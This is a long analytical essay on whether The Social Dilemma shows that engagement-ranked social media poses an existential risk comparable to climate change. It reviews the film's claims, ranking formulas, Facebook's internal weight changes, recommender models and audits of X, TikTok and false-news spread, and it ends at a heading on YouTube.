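# Is Social Media's Amplification of Harmful Content a Greater Existential Risk than Climate Change? The Case Made in The Social Dilemma

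## What The Social Dilemma claims, and what counts as an existential risk

*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 American documentary directed by Jeff Orlowski, is about the harm that social media does to its users and to society. The 94-minute film alternates interviews, many of them with former employees of technology companies, with acted scenes about a teenager whose phone draws him into an extremist movement. Several interviewees warn that the damage could end in civil war or the collapse of civilisation, which raises the question of whether social media threatens humanity more than climate change does. Answering it requires a careful reading of their claims, because the word "existential" covers several different dangers and the speakers do not separate them.

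### The film and its audience

Orlowski's two earlier documentaries, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, recorded what climate change was doing to glaciers and coral reefs. In Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, an interview from the 2020 Sundance Film Festival, he recalled that when college friends told him social media was an existential threat, he replied, "what the hell are you talking about?" Two years of conversations with people who had built the products changed his mind. He raised the film's money independently, turned down some that looked questionable, and kept final cut.

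*The Film*, a page on The Social Dilemma's website, lists 21 interviewees, 11 of whom had worked at Google, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Apple or Mozilla. Tristan Harris has by far the largest part. He was a design ethicist at Google, where he circulated an internal presentation about distraction in 2013. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change how companies design technology. Tim Kendall was Facebook's director of monetisation and then president of Pinterest. Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer who wrote a book urging people to delete their social media accounts. The other interviewees include Justin Rosenstein, co-inventor of Facebook's like button, Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook.

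Only one speaker in the film disputes its argument. At a conference in Chicago, he tells Harris that newspapers and television also brought new means of influence, and that people have met such a "new level" many times before. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, identifies him in a hostile review as the economist Kevin M. Murphy, and complains that the film-makers give credentials only for people on their own side. The choice of speakers limits what their testimony can establish. People who ran advertising at Facebook or recommendations at YouTube are good witnesses to what those companies built and why, but they have no such advantage on the causes of civil war or the survival of civilisation.

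The testimony is also older than the release date suggests. The film premiered at Sundance in January 2020, and Netflix released it on 9 September. Between those dates, the makers added material on COVID-19, according to the FAQ on the film's website. In a podcast interview that December, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Harris said that production had taken three to four years and that many of the interviews were years old. He also granted that YouTube had reduced some of the effects he had complained about.

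The shareholder letter attached to Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2020) reported that 38 million member households chose to watch *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days, making it Netflix's second most watched documentary feature, behind *American Murder*. "Chose to watch" is a generous measure. Daniel Frankel's *Netflix Cuts Definition of a 'View' Down to 2 Minutes* reports that since January 2020 Netflix had counted any household that played a title for two minutes, where it had previously required 70% of the running time. Netflix said the new count ran about 35% higher on average. If that average held here, the old rule would have given roughly 28 million households. The introduction to the podcast transcript *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), from The Great Simplification, gives a larger figure of over 100 million, but it counts people over several years, not households over four weeks.

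### From the feed to the existential threat

The interviewees' argument starts with how social media companies make money. Users pay nothing, so the companies earn their income from advertisers, and they earn more the longer people stay. In the unofficial transcript on the website Scraps from the Loft (2020), Harris names three goals that many technology companies share: keep people scrolling, get them to bring in friends, and sell as much advertising as possible. To meet those goals, engineers use records of what each person has clicked, watched and lingered on to build a model that predicts what will keep that person's attention next.

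Platforms apply these predictions through a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, react, comment or share. The older chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. In Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021), a conversation hosted by the Japanese banking group, Orlowski described the switch from chronological to engagement-based ranking as a turning point. He said companies found that a different order could lengthen a daily visit from, say, 28 minutes to 34, and took the extra minutes as proof that people liked the product.

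Amplification is the extra exposure a ranking algorithm gives content compared with a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. If a post would reach 100 people in a chronological feed but reaches 300 under engagement-based ranking, the algorithm has tripled its exposure. Without a baseline, we cannot separate what the algorithm added from what people would have read and passed on anyway. Harris says in the film that social media "amplifies exponential gossip and exponential hearsay", but he gives no baseline.

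The interviewees then describe what the ranking rewards. Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook operations manager, says that false information earns the companies more than the truth because "the truth is boring". Chaslot says that polarisation is very efficient at keeping people online. Harris says that technology crosses a threshold when it overpowers human weaknesses, long before it outdoes human intelligence, and he calls this "checkmate on humanity". He had made the same argument on stage in April 2019. Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019) summarised it as the claim that machine learning cannot match people at their best but has become very good at exploiting their weak points.

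Because every feed is personalised, McNamee says, there are now 2.7 billion versions of *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who does not know that his whole world is a television set. People who see different facts stop understanding how anyone could disagree with them. The interviewees' examples of the consequences range from flat-Earth videos to the mass killing of Rohingya in Myanmar.

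Harris is the first to explain, late in the film, why this should be *existential*. He asks where the existential threat is in a person scrolling on a phone and watching one more video. He answers that the threat is "the technology's ability to bring out the worst in society", rather than the technology itself. His examples include outrage, loneliness, mistrust, polarisation, election hacking and an inability to focus on real issues, and he says that a society in that condition can no longer heal itself. In another passage he calls disagreement about truth "the problem beneath other problems", because people who cannot agree on what is true "can't navigate out of any of our problems".

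Kendall and Lanier make stronger claims, more briefly. When an interviewer asks Kendall what he is most worried about, he replies that "in the shortest time horizon" it is civil war. Lanier says that if the status quo continues for 20 years, "we probably destroy our civilization through willful ignorance". In that case, he expects failure on climate change, democracies that decay into autocracy, and a ruined world economy, and he adds that "we probably, um, don't survive."

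These statements express fears rather than forecasts. Kendall was naming his greatest worry, without saying how likely he thought it was. Orlowski doubted him at first. He told the Boston radio station WBUR, in *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy*, that he changed his mind during the editing, when he found he could picture a society constantly exposed to outrage ending that way. Being able to picture an outcome is weak evidence that it will happen. Lanier does say "probably", and applies it to every item on his list. Read literally, that means humanity has a more than even chance of not surviving if nothing changes. He gives no reasoning to support such a high probability, and he may well have been speaking loosely.

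Critics objected to the film's causal story as well as its ending. *No, Social Media Isn't Destroying Civilization* (2020), a review in the socialist magazine Jacobin, complained that the film never hints at causes of extremism and depression outside social media, and suggested that the platforms may be reflecting a society that was already sick. "Never" is slightly unfair, because Rosenstein says on camera that the polarisation he describes exists "in spades" on cable television, which also sells attention to advertisers. But he says it in passing, and nobody in the film tries to estimate how much of the damage would remain if the feeds were different. When Robert Wiblin pressed Harris on the evidence in the podcast interview, Harris asked listeners to "zoom out and blur your eyes" and look at the overall direction instead of one algorithm in one month. That is a reasonable way to form a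 hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a null result about any particular platform or year can be dismissed as too narrow.

### Where the comparison with climate change came from

Nobody in the film ranks social media against climate change. Two people, Harris and Lanier, use the word "existential", and neither calls social media the greatest threat humanity faces.

The Social Dilemma mentions climate change by name three times. Rosenstein says that Google completes the words "climate change is" with "a hoax" in some cities and a warning about the destruction of nature in others. A vlogger in the acted storyline rants that climate change is both a hoax and real. Only Lanier's mention bears on the comparison, because he treats failure on climate change as something that social media would help to cause. Rosenstein also draws a parallel with the oil, timber and whaling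 industries, without naming the climate. Companies profit from a dead whale or a felled tree, he says, and "now we're the tree, we're the whale". He is comparing how companies make money, not the size of the two dangers.

A viewer could understandably come away thinking otherwise. In its programme note for *The Social Dilemma*, the Sundance Institute described civilisation as on a "programmed path toward self-destruction" and billed the film as "*An Inconvenient Truth* meets *The Matrix*", referring to Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also compared it to Gore's film a week before the Netflix release. The Psychologist (2020), the magazine of the British Psychological Society, introduced Orlowski as a maker of films about environmental threats who had now found another crisis "that claims to threaten our very existence". The page for WNYC Studios'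 episode *'The Social Dilemma'* quoted an IndieWire critic who had called the film a documentary "about how social media will kill us all".

Orlowski came closest to ranking the two threats while promoting the film. "This is the biggest issue of our time," he told WBUR nine days after its release. At Sundance he had said that he always looked for the biggest stories of the time and that climate change had been at the top of the list, which could fairly be taken to imply that something had replaced it. When the host of the Mizuho event suggested that the film presents social media as "almost equally an existential threat" to climate change, Orlowski neither accepted nor corrected the "almost equally". He replied that social media is breaking down the information ecosystem as climate change is breaking down the natural one.

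Orlowski and Harris constantly called the likeness "the climate change of culture" in interviews, though the phrase does not occur in the film. Harris told Wiblin that 40 or 50 years ago, some scientists studied dying reefs, others shrinking glaciers and others the loss of insects, with no common theory of what connected them. He thinks research on social media is at a similar stage. Shorter attention spans, isolation, polarisation and the loss of shared facts look like separate problems, but he traces them all to a business model that sells attention. Orlowski compares the industries. He says that fossil fuels looked like a gift at first, the harm came to light later, and the companies chose to hide it, and that technology companies have done the same.

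Both versions compare the structure of the two problems. A problem a thousandth the size of climate change could also have one cause with many symptoms, or come from one profitable industry whose harms fall on everybody else. Harris did give Wiblin a sort of ranking, but it covered only the harms of social media, and he put the loss of a shared reality at or near the top.

A second, more substantial link between the two subjects comes from Orlowski's tours with his climate films, where he kept meeting Americans who denied the science and who, he thought, were being given a different set of facts every day. This was one of his reasons for making *The Social Dilemma*, and it explains the claim on the film's website that social media is "a problem beneath all our other problems". If voters must agree on the facts before they will support climate action, and feeds prevent agreement, then someone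 who cares about the climate has a reason to fix the feeds first. But this argument is about which problem to tackle first, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that climate change will do far more damage.

### Three things that "existential" could mean

In everyday English an existential threat is a threat to the existence of almost anything, such as a newspaper, a company or a country's democracy. Researchers who study the worst possible futures use the term more strictly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of this definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost.

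An existential risk differs from a global catastrophic risk in that the harm would be permanent. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide, from which recovery may be possible. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, another philosopher, added a third term, "risk factor", for a condition that makes existential catastrophe from other causes more likely. His main example is war between great powers, which need not end humanity by itself but would make nuclear escalation and reckless weapons programmes more likely.

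With these terms in hand, the warnings in the film come apart into three claims that need different evidence.

*Social media could itself end civilisation.* Kendall's civil war and Lanier's "don't survive" are versions of this claim. To be an existential risk in the strict sense, feeds would have to cause violence or breakdown across most of the world that either kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to rebuild. A civil war in the United States would be a disaster with global effects, but countries have recovered from terrible civil wars. Anyone defending the claim has to explain how one country's war could lead to a permanent worldwide loss, most plausibly through nuclear weapons, and no one in the film does.

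*Social media could lock in a lasting dystopia.* Lanier's phrase "bizarre autocratic dysfunction" suggests this, as does McNamee's remark that dictators have never had a tool as effective as Facebook for controlling a population. Harris asks how people can wake up from the Matrix if they don't know they are in it. His question matters here because a dystopia counts as existential only if nobody can get out of it, and people who cannot perceive that they are being manipulated might never try. Evidence that social media helps autocrats win or keep power would be relevant but far from sufficient, because autocracies have usually ended eventually. A defender of the claim would have to show why these would last and why freer countries would become autocracies too.

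*Social media could stop humanity from solving its other problems.* Harris makes this claim when he says we "can't navigate out", Lanier when he warns that we will fail on climate change, and Orlowski when he describes social media as the problem beneath all the others. Under this claim, social media is a risk factor in Ord's sense. Its defenders have to show that feeds weaken a society's ability to agree and act, that they weaken it enough to change what governments do, and that some other danger, such as climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, is grave enough for the difference to matter. They don't have to show that a feed can kill everyone.

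Harris's account of the threat fits this last claim best, since he denies outright that the technology is the existential threat and places the danger in what a damaged society fails to do. But he also says that such a society "just devolves" into "a kind of chaos", which sounds like collapse without any outside danger. The choice between these readings changes how social media can be compared with climate change. If social media can end civilisation or lock in a dystopia, the probability of that can be compared with the probability of a climate catastrophe. If it is a risk factor, part of its harm comes through climate change, and the two cannot simply be ranked against each other.

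## Theory: why a feed ranked for engagement might favour harmful content

The film's warnings, from civil war to a society too divided to act on the climate, all start from the claim that engagement-based ranking gives harmful posts more exposure than they would otherwise get. The interviewees mostly have falsehoods, abuse and incitement in mind. This can happen without any engineer intending it, provided that people react to harmful posts in ways that raise a post's rank.

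### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, explains in the notes to its published code that it draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't. A model then estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers have given each action a weight. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts with the highest score first:

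score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The probabilities come from users' past behaviour, but the weights are the company's choice, and they can reverse the order of two posts. Here is an invented example:

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score counting likes only | Score with weights 1, 5, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
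| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If only likes count, the calm post ranks higher. If a comment or a share counts as much as five likes, the angry post scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.40, twice as much as the calm one. More generally, if comments and shares both have weight w, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.02w and the angry post scores 0.05 + 0.07w. These scores are equal when w is 1, so the angry post ranks higher whenever comments and shares count for more than likes.

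Different weights can put the calm post back on top. Suppose that users hide the angry post with probability 0.01 and never hide the calm one, and that engineers give hiding a weight of −30. The angry post's score drops from 0.40 to 0.10. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the formula that Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author answered 75 times as much, which rewards arguments. But the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that the formula also put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a user clicking "not interested". So whether engagement-based ranking favours harmful content depends on the weights and on how people respond.

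### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with friends and family. For *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) obtained the internal point system that the company used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. If every comment is counted as significant and every share as textless, the angry post in the example would score 1.40 on these points and the calm one 0.45.

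Zuckerberg publicly justified the change with research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. Internally, staff also worried that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that users might eventually leave. In tests that August, time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful.

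The problem came from the weight given to reshares and comments. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* investigation, reported a similar pattern for emoji reactions, which had been worth five likes each since 2017. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on toxic political posts and on misinformation about politics and health. The worked example assumed this link between anger and harm, but it is only a correlation, and one Facebook employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

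Some people thought the coverage made too much of the angry emoji. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, pointed out that "love" carried the same extra weight and that users clicked it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. Facebook therefore didn't single out anger for reward, but these totals don't show which posts gained. Angry reactions could still move a misleading political post up the feed, even if "love" reactions did the same for far more wedding photos.

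Better evidence comes from what happened when Facebook removed the reward. It cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and that September it set "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to two. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large the drop was, or whether the data scientists separated the effect of the new weights from that of other changes Facebook made at the time, such as no longer counting one-character comments.

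Other changes were harder to get approved. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains, because early tests had shown that this limited false content. Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

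### How publishers and users respond to the ranking

The film relies on two feedback loops that could make a small initial bias grow. In the first, publishers learn what ranks highly and make more of it. Rosenstein alludes to this when he says that clicking on clickbait creates a financial incentive for it. In the second, users' tastes shift towards what they are shown. Lanier goes as far as to say that a "gradual, slight, imperceptible change" in people's behaviour and perception is the product that platforms sell.

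The direct evidence is better for publishers. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were going viral while its articles on self-care and animals struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the algorithm change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These people had reasons to blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic. But the parties were admitting something unflattering, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

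*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) treats this loop as a game in which creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks that attract clicks. Engagement-based ranking rewards both, so the two tend to rise together, and users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended posts at random. In the model, the platform would also get more engagement by ranking on quality, but a real company would find this difficult because it can count clicks but not quality.

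The evidence that tastes shift is mostly theoretical. In the best-known model, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item rises by a small step each time she clicks on it and falls by the same step each time she passes it over. If the step is d and the chance of a click is p, her interest changes on average by d × (2p − 1). When p is above one half, her interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely, and when p is below one half, it tends to shrink. If she keeps seeing the item, her interest eventually rises or falls without limit. This happens soonest when the recommender always picks the items whose appeal is growing fastest. It also happens with random recommendations, but more slowly, because the drift comes from the user and the recommender only sets its speed.

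That result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one user, who has no friends to influence her and never gets bored with what she likes, and her interest in one item doesn't affect her interest in another. "Extreme" also means only that her interest has moved far from where it started, so an ever-growing interest in chess videos would count. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, 2022) builds models on different psychological effects, including mere exposure, where people come to like what is familiar, and hedonic adaptation, where the pleasure of something new wears off. These models behaved differently in simulation, so a theorist who assumes the wrong effect will predict the wrong drift in preferences.

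Harris makes the stronger claim that platforms profit by making people more predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain how a recommender could acquire such an incentive without anyone designing it. If engineers train it to maximise engagement over a long period, it can score better by moving users towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. In their simulation, a recommender trained this way pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the user's next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice.

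Many models also represent users as too passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) describes people who use a platform less to limit how far their opinions drift. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Ribeiro and colleagues simulated an algorithm that favours extreme content. In the simulation, users who blindly followed its recommendations, as Chaslot's rabbit hole requires, saw more of that content, while users who chose for themselves saw less.

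Extreme content can also spread without anyone's tastes changing. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested a small news platform with hundreds of people. Participants chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, similar to liking or sharing a post. They tended to click on articles that were near the top or matched their politics, and people with more extreme views highlighted more often. In the strongest setting of their model, a plain click adds one point to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 101, so the people who highlight most have far more influence over the ranking. Separate rankings for left, centre and right then show the moderate left the far left's favourites, and the same happens on the right.

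In a second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with one that had no personalisation and no reward for highlighting, and found that it made participants' reading more extreme and polarised. This is the strongest theoretical support for the film, because the crucial assumption, that extreme users engage more, came from observing real people. But the experiment changed personalisation and the reward together, and it measured what people clicked on rather than what they came to believe.

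### Why a company might correct its own feed

Harris argues on the podcast with Wiblin that companies confuse what we want with what we'll watch. Drivers on a San Francisco freeway all turn to stare at a car crash, and by the platforms' logic, he says, "car crashes are what the entire world wants." This is his answer to the objection that people open Facebook voluntarily, so the feed must be giving them something they value. The difference between wanting and watching matters most for signals people give unintentionally. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that ranking posts by how long people pause over them would amplify trashy content that people would never choose to share.

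But a company that misreads its users for long enough will lose them. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," a Facebook employee said in a training video about the 2018 change, and that summer many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Advertisers can leave too, if they don't want their brands next to abuse. The angry emoji also seems to have earned Facebook nothing, since activity didn't fall without it. This counts against the film's picture of companies trapped by their business model, although Facebook took three years to learn this about the emoji.

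This pressure works only on harms that users notice and mind. Wiblin pointed out that people who pick up false beliefs about policy mostly don't suffer the consequences themselves, so they have little reason to quit. Someone can enjoy a feed that flatters their side and misinforms them about the other, and advertisers may be happy to appear in it. The argument that social media is an existential risk is largely about harms of this kind.

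### Facebook's reply, and whether feeds only reflect their users

Facebook responded to the film in October 2020 with a seven-point statement, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*. Facebook complained that the film-makers had relied on people who left the industry years ago, and noted that Netflix also uses an algorithm to decide who should watch *The Social Dilemma*. Its most striking evidence was that the 2018 change had cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, or about a minute and a half for each of its roughly two billion users. This rebuts the claim that Facebook always maximises time. But the company was trying to increase comments and keep people coming back, so the figure doesn't show that it had stopped ranking for engagement.

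The strongest point in Facebook's statement is that the overwhelming majority of what people see is everyday material from friends and family, and that posts from polarising news sources are a tiny percentage even when they collect many comments. An algorithm could triple people's exposure to something very rare, and it would still be rare. The film gives no figures to rebut this. Facebook gave no figure for the share either, and even if the average is low, a minority of users could see a great many such posts.

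The statement also said that polarisation existed long before Facebook, which leads to a broader objection that algorithms only reflect human impulses. Harris partly concedes this when he says technology can "bring out the worst in society", since that implies the worst was already there. Ranking software can promote only what somebody has posted, and it learns to predict anger from people who did get angry.

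But the same impulses can produce very different feeds. In the worked example, changing only the weights puts the angry post on top, with the same two posts and the same readers. Aza Raskin, a former Mozilla designer, says in the film that platforms "tilt the floor" of human behaviour: "you're always free to walk up the hill, but fewer people do". A tilted floor describes platforms better than a mirror does. It also makes the film's claim a matter of degree, because a tilt can be too slight to matter, and we can find out how steep it is only by measuring real feeds.

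## Audits and platform records: what feeds show people

Researchers measure how much a feed amplifies harmful posts by auditing it. They record what the recommender system shows to real users or test accounts and compare that with a baseline. They know most about Twitter, now X, because its users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which serves as the baseline.

### Angry and partisan posts on X

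Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a shuffled order. Anger was already common in the chronological feed, where 52% of political tweets expressed it and 38% expressed hostility to the other political side. In the algorithmic feed, those shares were 62% and 46%.

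Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, but rated its political tweets lower by a small margin (0.18 standard deviations). This supports Harris's distinction between what people want and what they'll watch. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people seem to have objected mainly to hostility aimed at themselves.

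The study's baseline was a chronological feed that past ranking had already shaped, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and writers learn what it promotes. The true effect of ranking could therefore be larger than the difference between the two feeds. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall.

Twitter's own researchers had a much bigger sample. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million of these people with users who had the ranked feed. The study counted how many users in each group saw at least one tweet from each party's legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased every major party's reach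 and tripled it for some. In six of the seven countries, it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%.

Huszár and colleagues also checked whether ranking favours extremists, and found no evidence that it does. Where far-left or far-right parties held a substantial number of seats, the algorithm generally amplified them less than moderate parties. This is compatible with the findings of Milli and colleagues, who classified posts rather than authors, because an algorithm could amplify a far-right party less and still favour the angriest tweets by mainstream politicians. The advantage for the right appeared in the combined reach of each party, but the researchers detected no link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician.

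In newer audits of X, the algorithmic feed was consistently more hostile than the chronological one. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 test accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the American election of November 2024. A language model controlled each account, following a written description of a person's background and politics. The accounts split their time between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The table gives the share of each kind of post in the chronological feed, the relative change under the algorithm with its 95% confidence interval, and the implied share in the algorithmic feed.

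| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Change under the algorithm | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% (+9 to +20) | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% (+16 to +32) | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (−15 to +2) | 6.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% (+24 to +42) | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% (+14 to +70) | 5.4% |

A "polarising" post here is one that sets social groups against each other in moral terms. Software rated each post's toxicity. The average increase of 39% in toxic posts is small in absolute terms, since someone who reads 100 posts sees about five toxic ones instead of four. The algorithm raised the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but made no significant difference for right-leaning accounts.

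One possible reason is that the algorithm learns from arguments. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Gault (2026) describes a study of 715 American X users from September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match the values they had reported in a questionnaire, but the algorithm tended to boost posts that clashed with those values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but people often reply to posts they object to, and Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, thinks the algorithm learns more from replies than from more common reactions. The pattern was strongest among Democrats. Epstein also suggested that there may simply be more right-wing content on X. Replies can't fully explain the toxic posts, because Morosini and colleagues' test accounts couldn't reply.

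*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), adds that in summer 2023 the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. But ranking may matter less than which accounts a user follows. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter around the 2022 midterm elections, concludes that the algorithm changed how much partisan and low-quality material people saw, but these changes were small compared with the differences between people with left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

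These audits may already be out of date. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less of a "Battleground"* (2026). The following month, X published new ranking weights that count replies much less than before.

### TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists mostly of videos from strangers, so a chronological list of followed accounts makes a poor baseline. Researchers usually compare test accounts with each other instead. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such experiments in three states, and their accounts watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more recommendations matching their side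 than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the imbalance.

TikTok audits give less evidence of a slide into extremism than of a skew towards one party. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 test accounts that simulated an interest in polarising subjects such as vaccines and climate change. TikTok quickly moved them towards popular, safe topics. On American politics, it gradually showed them more videos from the opposing side, a pattern earlier audits had not found.

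*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audit findings reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly. Test accounts can also fail to trigger the behaviour researchers want to study. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get a noticeably partisan feed, so an audit that relied on passive watching might have concluded that TikTok does not personalise political content.

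### Does false news spread six times faster?

In the transcript on Scraps from the Loft, Harris cites an MIT study as showing that "fake news on Twitter spreads six times faster than true news", and asks what the world will look like when one has that advantage over the other. He is referring to *The spread of true and false news online*, which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral published in *Science* in 2018. They studied about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that start from one post) involving about three million people between 2006 and 2017.

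The number six comes from a narrow comparison of how long stories took to reach 1,500 people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones on average, but most stories never get that far. Only the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and true ones rarely passed 1,000. The finding that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted better summarises the general difference. The sample also leaves out most news, because the researchers included only stories investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organisations, and fact-checkers rarely check true stories that nobody doubts.

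More importantly for the film's argument, the study examined how people share stories. Vosoughi and colleagues found that removing suspected bots did not change their main conclusions, and suggested that people share false news because it is more novel and provokes stronger emotions. Twitter introduced personalised ranking only in 2016, ten years into the data. False stories must therefore have had much of their advantage while most feeds were chronological, and the study cannot show whether ranking later increased it.

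Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false news spread "deeper", through longer chains of retweets, and more broadly. But any cascade that reaches more people is likely to be deeper and broader. When Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data, comparing true and false cascades of the same size, they could no longer tell the two apart by shape. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) concludes that true and false news probably spread in similar ways, with false news simply more infectious. The finding that false stories reach more people still stands.

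Ranking could still make the problem worse. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm from its published code and ran it in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with links to low-credibility sites and 46% of the engagement with links to high-credibility ones. Because a post's score is a sum, many quick likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets or even increased it, while requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quotes reduced it. This shows how ranking might favour unreliable sources, but real users may respond differently from simulated ones. (Li and Gao also give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5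 for a like, so the 27-to-1 ratio that CSMaP gave for replies and retweets fits replies and likes.)

### YouTube's rabbit holes

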